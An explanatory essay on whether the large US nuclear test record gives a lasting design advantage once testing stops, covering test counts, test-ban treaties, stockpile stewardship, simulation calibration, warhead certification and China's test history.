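# Nuclear test data as an advantage that rivals cannot reproduce once testing stops

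## What did nuclear tests record, and how did testing stop?

A nuclear explosive test is an experiment in which a device produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Eight states have carried out just over 2,000 of these tests since 1945. The United States conducted about half of them, and its last was in September 1992. A state's test record is everything it keeps from its tests, including instrument readings, films, debris samples, design files and reports.

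People in Washington often argue that a permanent end to testing favours the United States, because its record is the largest and rivals could no longer add to theirs. They say computer simulation turns the old record into a lasting lead in warhead design. Outsiders have trouble checking this argument. Most of the records are secret, and the treaty that would make the halt permanent has never entered into force.

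### What a test measured

The yield of a test is the energy the explosion releases, stated as the equivalent weight of TNT. A kiloton is a thousand tons and a megaton is a million. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had a yield of 15 kilotons, all from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A modern warhead has two stages. The primary, a fission stage, sets off the secondary, which produces most of the yield, part of it from the fusion of light nuclei. Two American tests about two weeks apart in the autumn of 1952 show the difference in scale. The U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), lists a yield of 500 kilotons for the largest fission device and 10.4 megatons for an experimental thermonuclear device.

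People who maintain warheads worry most about the primary. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton professor who took part in the 1993 deliberations, writes in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) that its reliability is "of the greatest concern." If the primary underperforms, the secondary may not go off as intended, and the warhead would then lose most of its yield.

The United States conducted 839 of its tests underground, 763 of them in vertical shafts. Icecap, a joint shaft test with Britain, was nearly ready in the spring of 1993 but never took place. Von Hippel writes that crews had prepared a hole eight feet across and 1,600 feet deep, with a tower above it holding a rack of instruments. The warhead would have hung from the bottom of the rack. In a shaft test, the instruments have to send their readings to the surface in the instant before the explosion destroys them. Afterwards,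 crews could drill back towards the cavity, collect gas and debris, and analyze their chemistry to determine how much of the nuclear material had reacted.

Other tests measured what an explosion does to equipment. In Diamond Sculls, fired in a Nevada tunnel in July 1972, radiation travelled 2,000 feet down a tapered pipe to test chambers 27 feet across, and fast-closing doors then shut out the flying debris. Safety experiments checked that a device would not produce a nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive went off by accident. Every sizeable underground explosion also shook the ground, which any country with good seismometers could record. The U.S. Department of Energy publishes the times and coordinates of explosions so that the operators of today's monitoring network can calibrate their stations, but it publishes none of the readings from the instrument racks.

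The department sorts its 1,149 detonations by main purpose. It classes 890 as weapons related, meaning that they gathered data on nuclear devices, and 100 as studies of weapons effects. Another 88 were safety experiments, 36 explored civilian uses such as excavation, 28 were joint tests with Britain, and 7 were for research on detecting explosions. This total therefore overstates the number of detonations that bear directly on warhead design, but it is hard to say by how much, because one detonation could serve several purposes and the list gives only the main one.

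### How many tests each state carried out

The usual figures come from *The Nuclear Testing Tally* of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the test ban.

| State | Tests | Of these, underground | First test | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 815 | 16 July 1945 | 23 September 1992 |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | 496 | 29 August 1949 | 24 October 1990 |
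| France | 210 | 160 | 13 February 1960 | 27 January 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | 24 | 3 October 1952 | 26 November 1991 |
| China | 45 | 22 | 16 October 1964 | 29 July 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 6 | 9 October 2006 | 3 September 2017 |
| India | 3 | 3 | 18 May 1974 | 13 May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 2 | 28 May 1998 | 30 May 1998 |
| Total | 2,056 | 1,528 | | |

Many publications give the American total as 1,054. This is the Department of Energy's figure, and it includes 24 underground tests that Britain carried out jointly with the United States. The Arms Control Association counts those tests as British. The department now divides its total into 1,026 American and 28 joint tests because it reclassified four experiments on storage and transport accidents as joint tests. Adding 1,054 to Britain's 45 counts the shared tests twice.

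A test can also contain more than one explosion. For their 1974 treaty on underground testing, the United States and the Soviet Union defined a single test as all explosions within a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second. Sixty-three American tests contained several explosions, so the country's 1,054 tests produced 1,149 detonations. By the same rule, India's three explosions of 11 May 1998 count as one test, as do Pakistan's five of 28 May. The last Soviet test set off eight charges, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*.

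Counts of nuclear tests also differ in what they leave out. The American list covers detonations of any yield, including safety experiments that released no nuclear energy and so were not nuclear explosions. An earlier edition, *Announced United States Nuclear Tests*, omits 24 small physics experiments of the 1950s that used chemical explosives and a little plutonium. Older totals are also lower because some underground tests were still secret. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Announced United States nuclear tests, July 1945–December 1991* states that it does not list them. The Arms Control Association leaves out a suspected explosion over the South Atlantic in 1979 that no government has officially called a nuclear test, though the group considers the evidence strong.

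None of these choices changes the comparison much. According to the table, the United States conducted about 23 times as many tests as China but only 1.4 times as many as the Soviet Union. If the advantage depends on the number of tests, the United States has a much larger one over China than over Russia.

### From the first moratorium to the treaty

The first halt lasted less than three years. On 31 October 1958 the United States began a moratorium, a halt that a state declares and can end on its own, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would also refrain. The three nuclear powers of the time had conducted 116 tests that year, up from 55 in 1957. No state tested in 1959. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, the United States followed within the month, and 1962 became the busiest year on record, with 178 tests worldwide. The Soviet Union carried out 138 tests in 1961 and 1962,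 nearly a fifth of all it would ever conduct, which suggests that a state that resumes testing at full scale can add a lot to its record quickly.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and space. France and China did not join it and continued testing above ground. The treaty affected where the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than how often. The United States still conducted between 38 and 56 tests a year for the rest of the decade, not counting joint tests. In 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Disputes over verification delayed the treaty's entry into force until December 1990, but both countries observed the limit from March 1976 and could no longer test more powerful warheads at full yield.

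Mikhail Gorbachev declared a Soviet moratorium in August 1985 and kept it through 1986, but the Reagan administration did not join, and the Soviet Union resumed testing. Public anger in Kazakhstan then forced the closure of the main Soviet test site. After one further test in the Arctic, Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, and Boris Yeltsin extended it.

This time the US Congress responded. The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment of 1992, which President George H. W. Bush signed reluctantly, suspended American testing for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 tests, for specific safety and reliability problems, before a complete stop on 30 September 1996. The last American test had taken place on 23 September 1992, days before the law took effect. In the spring of 1993 the weapons laboratories asked to conduct all 15 tests. Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, was not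 persuaded they were necessary, and in July President Clinton announced that the United States would not conduct them. Von Hippel attended O'Leary's meeting with the laboratory directors and had himself doubted the technical case for the tests, so his account comes from a participant who had taken a side.

France and China both tested after the United States had stopped. France carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996, and China carried out seven, roughly a sixth of its total, between 1993 and July 1996.

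Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in the summer of 1996, and it opened for signature on 24 September. India and Pakistan, which had not signed, tested in May 1998. On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting present. Approval needed 67 votes. Senators disagreed over whether anyone could verify the ban and whether warheads would stay reliable without testing. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023. President Putin cited the American failure to ratify.

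### Where the law stands

The CTBT prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. The United States reads this as a zero-yield standard, which forbids any self-sustaining chain reaction. Subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but never reach such a reaction, are still allowed.

By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing for its entry into force. The treaty takes effect only 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026), and nine of the 44 are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in force; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Until the treaty takes effect,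 no state can demand an inspection on another's territory, although more than 90 per cent of the 337 planned monitoring facilities already operate. Even after that, a party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

The legal restraints on testing by the two largest nuclear powers are currently fairly weak. The treaties of 1963 and 1974 still apply to both, but neither forbids an underground test of 150 kilotons or less. The American law of 1992 no longer prevents testing either. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* quotes its text, under which the prohibition lapses once a foreign state tests after September 1996, and several have done so. The remaining restraints are national moratoria. Lendon reported in *Good news* (2026) that both Trump and Putin ordered preparations for testing in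 the autumn of 2025, though no nuclear test is publicly known to have followed.

### The claim in four premises

Steven Pifer (2024), in *The logic for US ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, gives perhaps the clearest version of the argument, writing that bringing the treaty into force would "lock in an American advantage in knowledge gained from nuclear testing". He cites the larger number of American tests, the additional information each probably produced, and the American programme for maintaining warheads without testing, which he considers unmatched. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported the same reasoning applied to a return to testing, with the prediction that if the United States resumed, others would follow and get a chance to catch up.

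Taken apart, the claim needs four things to be true:

1. The test records of the nuclear powers are unequal, in America's favour.
2. Rivals cannot regenerate the missing data while testing is halted.
3. Good simulation of warheads depends on data from past tests.
4. The resulting lead therefore lasts.

The inequality in the number of tests is undisputed. An inequality in quality is likely, but there is little public evidence for it. Pifer recalls visiting the Soviet test site in 1988 and seeing a shaft about three feet wide. An American colleague remarked that shafts in Nevada were usually eight to ten feet wide, which left room for more instruments. The Icecap hole fits that remark, but Pifer describes only one Soviet shaft, and the Soviet Union conducted 496 underground tests.

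Whether rivals can regenerate the data depends on how long the halt lasts and whether every country observes the same limit. Halts can end, as one did when testing resumed in 1961 and 1962 after a moratorium. American officials have also questioned whether Russia and China keep to zero yield, though both deny carrying out tests, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) notes.

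The premise about simulation concerns weapons codes, the computer programs that simulate how a nuclear device behaves. Von Hippel describes American laboratories checking their simulations against laser experiments and subcritical experiments with plutonium. Both produce new data without a nuclear explosive test, and other states can build similar facilities. The premise holds only if past explosions supply something that these experiments cannot.

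Even if all of this is true, test data gives a state a lasting lead only if its rivals need what they lack. A state whose existing warheads already do what it wants may lose little by being unable to test better ones. Whether there is a lead also depends on what is being compared. The usual public measure of an advanced design is its yield-to-weight ratio, the warhead's yield divided by its weight, and American warheads were ahead of Russian ones by that measure. But the American laboratories once argued that this refinement was a disadvantage, because without testing their warheads would be harder to keep in working order than the heavier Russian designs.

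## How do old test data help judge a warhead that may not be exploded?

A weapons code divides a warhead into millions of small pieces and calculates how each one changes over many tiny time steps. It needs data on how every material behaves at pressures and temperatures far outside ordinary experience, and physicists have only some of those data. Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, the two laboratories that design American warheads, have always had to fill the gaps with approximations. *Nova Laser Experiments and Stockpile Stewardship*, a 1997 Livermore article, acknowledges that these were unavoidable. The laboratories correct the approximations with results from past explosions, though they now use those results quite differently than they did before 1992.

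### Fitting the code to the test

While testing continued, the approximations did little harm. The Department of Energy (2017) describes a continual cycle in which the laboratories designed a weapon, exploded it and used what they learned in the next design. In *Without Testing*, Martz (2014), a plutonium specialist who has worked at Los Alamos since the 1980s, writes that designers knew just enough to make a good guess at how a device would perform, then exploded it in Nevada to find out. It usually worked, and when it failed they did not always understand why. If the whole device worked, they assumed that its components did too, froze the design and built copies as exactly as they could.

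George Miller, a former director of Livermore who was responsible for more than a dozen tests, writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) that very little information escapes from the inside of an exploding device to a place where instruments can record it. According to Miller, designers could infer the yield and a few other overall results, but a test rarely showed why the device had behaved as it did. They relied on simulation to explain the results, and adjusted the code until its output agreed with the test.

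This adjustment, called calibration, had limits. Suppose a code predicts an output of 80 and the test gives 100. The designer multiplies some quantity in the code by 1.25 to make the results match. For the next device the code again predicts 80, but the test gives 88, so the factor has to be 1.1. The factor makes up for physics missing from the code, and nobody can tell which value a third device would need. This hardly matters as long as the laboratory can explode the third device. Miller reports that real calibrations were extensive and specific to individual tests, and that designers often needed different ones for tests within the same family of designs.

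### Matching many tests at once

Before testing ended, designers mostly wanted to know whether a new concept would work. Under stockpile stewardship, the American programme for maintaining warheads without nuclear explosive tests, they mostly want to know whether an existing warhead still works after its parts have aged or some have been replaced. No past test answers this directly, because nobody has exploded the warhead in its present condition.

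According to the Department of Energy, its scientists responded to the end of testing by breaking the operation of a weapon into steps, studying each step with models and experiments, and then joining the steps in large simulation codes. Before anyone relies on such a code, its developers use it to simulate devices that the United States exploded decades ago and compare the output with the recorded results. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirms that its scientists still use data from the 928 tests in Nevada in this way.

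Simulation codes now have to meet a higher standard than they used to. With enough adjustable quantities, a developer can make almost any code match one test, so such a match is weak evidence that the physics is right. If the same settings reproduce dozens of different tests, the adjustments are much less likely to explain the agreement. Miller writes that developers now check a code against all the tests in a broad category of warheads at once, often with no significant change in calibration. One such category is warheads with insensitive high explosive, which resists accidental detonation. He also admits that no single approach to simulation can yet describe the whole American test record. Some of the old adjustments are therefore still in use.

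Even when a simulation matches many old tests well, the match is limited as evidence because the developers knew the results beforehand. They also cannot repeat a test whose result puzzles them. Partly for these reasons, the laboratories run new experiments on separate parts of the physics. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes the main types. Reis led the design of the stewardship programme as an assistant secretary of energy in the 1990s.

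| Source of data | What it can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrodynamic test | How the parts of a primary move when its chemical explosive fires | Plutonium, for which another metal substitutes, and any release of nuclear energy |
| Subcritical experiment | How plutonium behaves under an explosive shock | A self-sustaining chain reaction |
| Fusion laser experiment | How matter behaves at temperatures and pressures close to those in a nuclear explosion | The size and actual parts of a warhead |
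| Past nuclear test | The combined result of every step in a complete device | Aged or altered parts, most of the internal detail and any chance to repeat it |

Rebound, the programme's first American subcritical experiment, compared new plutonium with old in a Nevada mine on 2 July 1997. In a more recent Livermore experiment, described in the trade magazine R&D World, physicists radiographed an implosion and found that the images closely matched their simulations. Laser experiments cover a later stage of a weapon's explosion. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, points out that matter at very high energy density produces most of a weapon's energy, and laser facilities create such matter on a small scale.

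However, researchers cannot simply add together the results for each step. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Stockpile Stewardship Program* explains that the details affecting a warhead's overall performance often interact nonlinearly, so a small change in one place can have a disproportionate effect in another. Each step of a calculation may agree with its own experiment while the overall result is still wrong. A 2012 briefing by Los Alamos National Laboratory lists underground test data for both halves of the sequence, alongside subcritical experiments for the part before the nuclear reaction and laser experiments for the part after it begins. Past explosions are the only source of data that covers all the steps together, including the release of nuclear energy.

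### Margin divided by uncertainty

The laboratories turn all this into a judgement about a warhead through a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The margin, M, is how far predicted performance exceeds the minimum needed. The uncertainty, U, is how wrong the prediction could be. In a 2018 talk to the American Physical Society, Roy Schwitters, a physicist at the University of Texas, expressed confidence as the ratio of the two:

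confidence = M / U = (predicted output − minimum output) / uncertainty

If the ratio is above 1, the warhead still exceeds its minimum even when the prediction is wrong by the full uncertainty. If the ratio is below 1, it might not. The following example uses invented, unitless numbers for one warhead that two states assess with the same code. Only one state has a large test record to check the code against.

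| | With the test record | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted output | 10 | 10 |
| Minimum needed | 7 | 7 |
| Margin | 3 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | 1.5 | 4 |
| Lowest output consistent with the prediction | 8.5 | 6 |
| Margin divided by uncertainty | 2 | 0.75 |

The warhead is the same in both columns and would perform identically, so the only advantage in this example is knowledge. The state with the test record can rely on the warhead, while the other state has to allow for an output of 6, which is too low.

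The second state can raise its ratio in other ways, by reducing the uncertainty with new experiments or by building a warhead with a larger margin. Schwitters hopes that new experiments will also bring American uncertainties below what simulation and old test data alone allow. With an uncertainty of 4, a ratio of 2 requires a margin of 8, so the predicted output would have to be 15 instead of 10. Such a warhead would probably be heavier or use more nuclear material.

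Martz writes that American designers of the Cold War accepted low margins to get the greatest yield from the lightest warhead and the least plutonium. A state with such warheads needs to keep its uncertainty about their performance small, so it depends more on its test record than a state with cruder designs does. The laboratories have since tried to reduce this dependence by increasing margins, which Miller describes as a standing aim of the programme. He notes that designers can often do this without adding nuclear material.

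The example uses a single ratio, but a real warhead has a margin at each step of its operation. A shortfall at one step carries over to the next, so that ratio can hide the weakest point. The example also assumes a minimum of 7, which in practice has to be estimated. According to Miller, some American tests from the late 1960s onwards varied materials and manufacturing tolerances to find the limits of what would work. The test record therefore helps to estimate the minimum as well as to reduce the uncertainty around the prediction.

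A more serious problem is that the uncertainty is an estimate. If experts believe it is 1.5 when it is really 4, they will calculate a ratio of 2 and be too confident in the warhead. The calculation also leaves out any effect that no one has thought of. The drop from 4 to 1.5 is assumed for this example. The American advantage in simulation depends on the real size of that drop, which the laboratories do not publish.

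### The annual certification

Certification is the laboratories' formal judgement that a warhead type is safe and will work. Miller disputes the common belief among outsiders that tests used to settle this question. He describes certification as a statement of expert confidence based only partly on tests, which he thinks were frequently not the most important source. With very few exceptions, he writes, no stockpiled weapon ever exploded in the form and conditions in which the military would use it. There were also never enough tests to calculate a failure rate.

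The judgement now follows an annual procedure:

1. The teams responsible for each warhead present their findings to the director of their laboratory. A team from the other design laboratory and an internal "red team" examine the same data and try to find faults.
2. The directors of the three weapons laboratories (the third is Sandia, which handles engineering) each write an assessment. They must state whether a nuclear test is necessary.
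3. The commander of US Strategic Command, who would direct the use of the weapons, takes advice from a separate panel of experts and writes an independent assessment.
4. The secretaries of energy and defence pass the assessments to the president.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Nuclear Deterrence* records that the laboratory completed its 23rd annual assessment cycle in fiscal year 2018, in which Livermore and Los Alamos reviewed each other's weapons. The assessments have continued to find that no nuclear test is technically necessary.

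Part of the evidence comes from weapons that the military returns each year for inspection. Technicians take a few of them apart and measure how the components have changed. According to Martz, these inspections led the three laboratories to open 156 investigations into significant findings between 1995 and 2005. In 75 cases, the laboratories saw no reason to expect any effect on safety, security or performance. The other 81 led to a changed component or a new restriction on how the military could store or use the weapon. Of those 81, only 18 concerned the nuclear components, where a nuclear test might have been informative. The other 63 arose in parts that engineers can generally test without a nuclear explosion, so old nuclear test data had little direct relevance to most of the problems found in that decade.

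Critics have doubted the procedure from the start. During the Senate's test ban debate in October 1999, Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch wrote that nobody had made the scientific case for maintaining warheads over the long term without testing. Reis and colleagues accept that this scepticism was arguably justified then, because most of the new facilities did not yet exist. In a 2025 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, the target of Miller's assessment, Mark Schneider calls certification a "quasi-political exercise" and compares the method to putting a new aircraft into service without ever flying it. He also thinks the laboratories have acquired a vested interest in certification.

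Miller replies that a refurbished warhead is no more new than a refurbished Chevrolet from the 1980s. This is a fair answer for warheads that engineers have restored to a tested design, but less convincing for new ones. The charge of vested interest could also apply to Miller, who helped to create the programme and ran one of its laboratories, and most of the successes he cites remain classified. His testimony to Congress in March 1992 that it would be imprudent to limit testing further counts somewhat in his favour. He also names overconfidence as the main risk for the laboratories today and recommends an external review with access to all the classified data. The last comparable review he knows of dates from 1999.

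### Predicting inside and outside the tested range

A code that has reproduced many old tests is more trustworthy for warheads similar to the ones tested. Predicting the effect of a new part that changes a tested warhead slightly requires only a small extrapolation from known results, but in an unfamiliar design, errors that never affected the old comparisons may become important. Miller writes that the method is valid as long as any changes remain well grounded in past test data and the margins are sufficient. He calls the range of designs that past tests cover the "design space."

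The Reliable Replacement Warhead was the first serious attempt to find out how far this range extends. Between May 2005 and December 2006, Martz led the Los Alamos and Sandia team that designed one of the two competing proposals. The new warhead was to fit existing missiles and have no new military capability. Designers would put less emphasis than before on yield for a given weight, and use the space and weight this freed for better safety and security features. The warhead would also be easier to build and take apart. Martz describes the hardest requirement as making the military confident enough to deploy it without a nuclear test.

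The proposed replacement could have a larger margin because it was less finely tuned, but it would also bring more uncertainty because nobody had exploded it. How much more would depend on how closely it resembled tested designs. Suppose, in the invented units used above, that a replacement raises the predicted output from 10 to 13 and doubles the margin to 6. If the design is close enough to tested ones for the uncertainty to stay at 1.5, the ratio of margin to uncertainty rises from 2 to 4. If its unfamiliar features raise the uncertainty to 6, the ratio falls to 1, and the old warhead was the better choice.

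Political opponents objected mainly that the warhead was too much like a new weapon and would send the wrong message to countries that the United States wanted to keep from acquiring nuclear arms. The government cancelled the programme in 2009, although designers later used many of its ideas in refurbishing existing warheads. Martz regards the programme as proof that stewardship had matured, because the military had accepted a new design without a test. But he was defending his own team's work, and accepting a design on paper is weaker evidence than certifying a finished warhead, which the laboratories never had to do.

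They expect to take it with the W87-1, a warhead for the planned Sentinel missile. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) calls it the first modern warhead to be entirely newly manufactured. It will use new materials and production methods, and the first finished unit is due in fiscal year 2033. The laboratory expects better design and assessment tools to allow certification without a nuclear explosive test. It discloses only one thing about the W93, a Los Alamos design, which is that planners have arranged production dates so the two warheads compete as little as possible for the same factories.

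Miller discusses the designs now under consideration as a group, without naming them. They have roughly the same size, weight and yield as earlier warheads, and although they differ from tested designs in some details, he places them within the well-tested range. He accepts that the physical objects could be called new, but he thinks the questions they raise fall somewhere between those about an ageing warhead and those about a completely untested concept. The people who make the technical judgement that a particular design lies within the range are the ones who want to build it. Outsiders cannot make that judgement themselves because the designs and the test data are secret.

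Livermore's fusion laser, the National Ignition Facility, is a public example of what can go wrong when codes are used further beyond past test data. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that Livermore also uses its weapons codes to design the laser's tiny fuel capsules. When Livermore planned the facility, the best such codes indicated that the laser could ignite a capsule. Reis and colleagues reported in 2016 that it had still not done so. By then, better instruments and full three-dimensional simulations had shown that small imperfections distorted the capsules far more than physicists had expected. Even the plastic membrane that held a capsule in place, 110 nanometres thick, disturbed the result. The facility achieved ignition in December 2022. A fuel capsule is very different from a warhead, so this history does not show that the codes are wrong about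 warheads. But no one had ever ignited a capsule with a laser, so the designers had no past successes to check their prediction against. They could at least try again after the first failures, which is not possible with a warhead that may not be exploded.

### The energy balance discrepancy

One case shows how old tests can remain useful. In the 1960s Livermore developed its first codes that could follow the flow of matter and radiation in two dimensions. When physicists applied them to past tests, the results seemed to violate the conservation of energy, the rule that energy can change form but cannot appear or vanish. Miller, quoting the laboratory's later account, calls this a mystery of missing energy.

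The laws of physics obviously still held, so the codes had to be missing something. Decades of further testing did not reveal what it was. The problem became urgent only in 1992, when designers could no longer check a new warhead by exploding it.

A team under the Livermore physicist Omar Hurricane worked for about a decade on what seems to be the same problem. Hurricane received a government award in 2009 for advancing the understanding of a longstanding anomaly in nuclear weapons physics, according to DOE Office of Science's *Omar Hurricane, 2009*. Neither that source nor Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's announcement, *Omar Hurricane wins E.O. Lawrence Award*, mentions energy balance. But Miller, who nominated Hurricane, wrote that he himself had worked on the same anomaly as a weapon designer nearly 30 years earlier. In a separate press kit, the laboratory claims to have produced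 the first three-dimensional quantitative model of energy balance in an exploding nuclear weapon.

Hurricane compared the work to modelling planetary orbits. Knowing that gravity holds the planets in orbit helps, but one still has to build a mathematical model that predicts the orbits and compare it with observation. His team likewise identified the physical processes involved, which belonged to two very different areas of physics, then wrote programs to make predictions about them and ran new experiments to check the theory. Bruce Goodwin, who headed the weapons programme at Livermore, said the resulting model could predict warhead performance across a wide range of conditions.

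The solution is classified, and every public account of it comes from the government or the laboratory that found it. If those accounts are right, physicists could finally explain the same readings that had once only forced designers to correct their codes, and could now use them as evidence for a physical model. Miller reports more generally that improved simulations have explained many old anomalies and made significant adjustments unnecessary. The value of a test record therefore depends partly on the quality of its owner's codes, and can increase long after the last explosion.

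Physicists found the discrepancy only because they compared a code with real explosions, a check that a state with few tests would lack. A laboratory with the same code but no tests to compare it with would have had the same error and no sign of it.

### Tests in place of understanding

When testing ended, Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, brought together experts from across the weapons complex to decide what should replace it. They concluded that they would have to reverse their approach by measuring the properties of each material, modelling each process and calculating the behaviour of the whole device from its parts. Martz, who later worked with Hecker at Stanford University, calls nuclear testing "the world's biggest shortcut" because it had spared designers from having to understand every detail of how a weapon worked.

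This account weakens the premise that good simulation depends on past tests. If weapons designers relied on tests because they lacked scientific understanding, then better understanding can partly replace tests, in other states as well as in the United States. A state can also have a large test record and still not understand important physics, as the energy balance problem showed for decades. When the United States began its new programme, it had conducted more than a thousand tests but still lacked accurate data on how plutonium compresses under a shock.

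The new approach still needs the old results. Martz says the calculations are checked against past nuclear tests and new experiments. A state with a short test record has fewer past results to compare, and no experiment short of a nuclear explosion fully replaces them.

According to Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons Is More Important Than Ever*, Reis argued in the early 1990s that after 1,000 explosions a few more would reveal little about existing weapons. This suggests that a state's advantage in knowledge grows more slowly than its number of tests. If so, the last few hundred American tests probably added much less to the country's advantage than the first few hundred, although more tests of new designs could still have been useful.

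American test results are useful for checking codes on American designs and on others that closely resemble them. A rival with few warhead types needs enough results from its own designs to trust its predictions about them, but it does not need to match the whole American record. It may not even need very good simulation. Martz writes that Russia kept its warhead factories open and replaces old weapons with newly made ones, which reduces the need to predict how an aged warhead will behave.

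The premise still holds in a narrower form. Past tests are most valuable to a state that has warheads with small margins and wants to alter them or keep them much longer than their designers intended. This describes the United States well. Miller goes further and concludes that the test record and the stewardship programme together put the country in a position of strength, and that no other country has similar capabilities. However, his evidence concerns American confidence in American warheads, and he does not compare American codes or test data with those of any other state. A rival with far greater uncertainty could still trust its warheads if it is willing to accept a heavier design or keep building one it has already tested.

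## How many tests does a modern warhead design need?

Test totals are a poor measure of a country's lead in test data, because some tests teach much more than others and states want to know different things. People who see an American lead in the test record usually point to these totals, 1,030 tests against China's 45.

Some bombs need no test. The United States had never tested the design it used at Hiroshima. Its test in New Mexico three weeks earlier was of a more difficult design, which it then used at Nagasaki. South Africa built six bombs of the simpler kind by the end of the 1980s and later dismantled them, with no confirmed test. Two-stage warheads small enough to fit several on one missile are much more demanding. The five states that indisputably have two-stage warheads each carried out at least 45 tests. Britain and China stopped at 45, and Britain had a lot of American help.

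### Sorting the American total

Some American tests had little to do with weapon design. The U.S. Department of Energy classes 890 of its 1,149 detonations as weapons related. If the same share applies to the 1,030 tests, about 800 were weapons related, or roughly 18 for every Chinese test instead of 23. Excluding Chinese tests that were not weapons related would probably raise the ratio a little, so the purposes of the tests do not explain the gap.

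The number of different weapons explains more of the US test count. By the usual count, the United States built about 65 types of nuclear bomb and warhead, an average of about 14 weapons-related detonations per type. This average is crude because it includes experiments with ideas that never became weapons, and because some types were variants of others and needed few tests of their own.

Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the United States once had a nuclear weapon for almost every kind of military confrontation, including artillery shells, landmines and devices carried in a backpack. A comparison of missile warheads leaves out many of these types. China wanted far fewer. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, a review of recent books on the Chinese programme, writes that Deng Xiaoping and other senior officials stopped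 work on two types of tactical warhead. They also decided not to deploy a neutron bomb that Chinese scientists had developed by 1988, though the work on it was still useful because the scientists had combined it with their research on smaller warheads.

### Why further tests teach less

Elementary statistics gives one reason for Reis's view that a few more tests after the first thousand would reveal little about existing weapons. Suppose that every test measures the same quantity and that each measurement is off by a random amount. The error of the average then shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, n:

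error of the average = error of one test / √n

With 45 tests, the error is about 15 per cent of the error from a single test, and with 1,030 it is about 3 per cent. The longer record contains 23 times as many tests but is less than 5 times as precise. One more test would reduce the error by about 1 per cent for the state with 45 tests and by only 0.05 per cent for the state with 1,030.

This calculation overstates the advantage of the larger record in one way, because averaging removes only random error. If the weapons code lacks some piece of physics, every comparison may be off in the same direction, and repeating the test will not remove the error, as Livermore found with its energy balance problem.

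The calculation also poorly describes real testing, because designers rarely repeated a measurement. They mostly wanted to try something new, and a test outside the range of earlier ones can teach far more than its place in the sequence suggests. Suppose developers have checked a code against fifty devices of sizes 1 to 5, in invented units. A fifty-first device of size 3 will probably confirm what they know, but one of size 8 could show that the code is wrong about large devices, which none of the first fifty tests would have revealed.

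China's hydrogen bomb shows how much a few well-chosen tests can achieve. An account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) dates the first Chinese hydrogen bomb test to 28 December 1966, two years and two months after the country's first atomic explosion. None of the other four early nuclear powers moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb so quickly. Others date the Chinese hydrogen bomb to a much larger explosion in June 1967. The December test was China's fifth. The United States had carried out 30 tests before its first full thermonuclear explosion in 1952, more than seven years after its first atomic test.

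According to the account, China developed its bomb without foreign help. But its scientists knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible because three countries had already built one, an advantage the American designers of 1952 lacked. A country that comes later can also skip some of the approaches that others tried and dropped, if it finds out about them.

It would therefore be better to compare how many different questions each country's tests answered. No government publishes such a list.

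### China's last two warhead designs

The closest thing to one for China is the work of Hui Zhang, a physicist trained in Beijing and now at Harvard's Belfer Center, who also wrote the account of the hydrogen bomb. Zhang (2025), in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, examines the purpose and technical details of each Chinese test from 1964 to 1996. He counts 46 tests instead of the usual 45 because he concludes that China exploded two devices at once on 8 June 1996. Hecker finds this convincing. Under the rule the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974, the two explosions might count as a single test if they were close enough together.

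Zhang's main conclusion is that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than most outsiders had thought. He states it in general terms in a conference paper, *Development of China's Nuclear Warhead Miniaturization and Its Strategic Implications* (2025). The specific figures below come from his book, as reported in Mark Schneider's *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* (2026), which cites the pages. Schneider, who also criticised American certification, wants the United States to resume testing. The figures support his case, so they need more caution than if they were quoted directly from Zhang.

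| Warhead | Tested | Weight | Yield | Yield per kilogram | Zhang's efficiency rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "535" | 1992 | 210 kg | 425 kilotons | 2.0 kilotons | About 80% of the American W88 |
| "5×5" | By 1996 | 95 kg | 95 kilotons | 1.0 kiloton | About 90% of the American W76 |

The W88 and W76 arm the Trident missiles on American submarines. Zhang made up the name "5×5" because he does not know its Chinese name. According to Schneider, Zhang links the 535 to the DF-31 intercontinental missile and the 5×5 to the newer DF-41.

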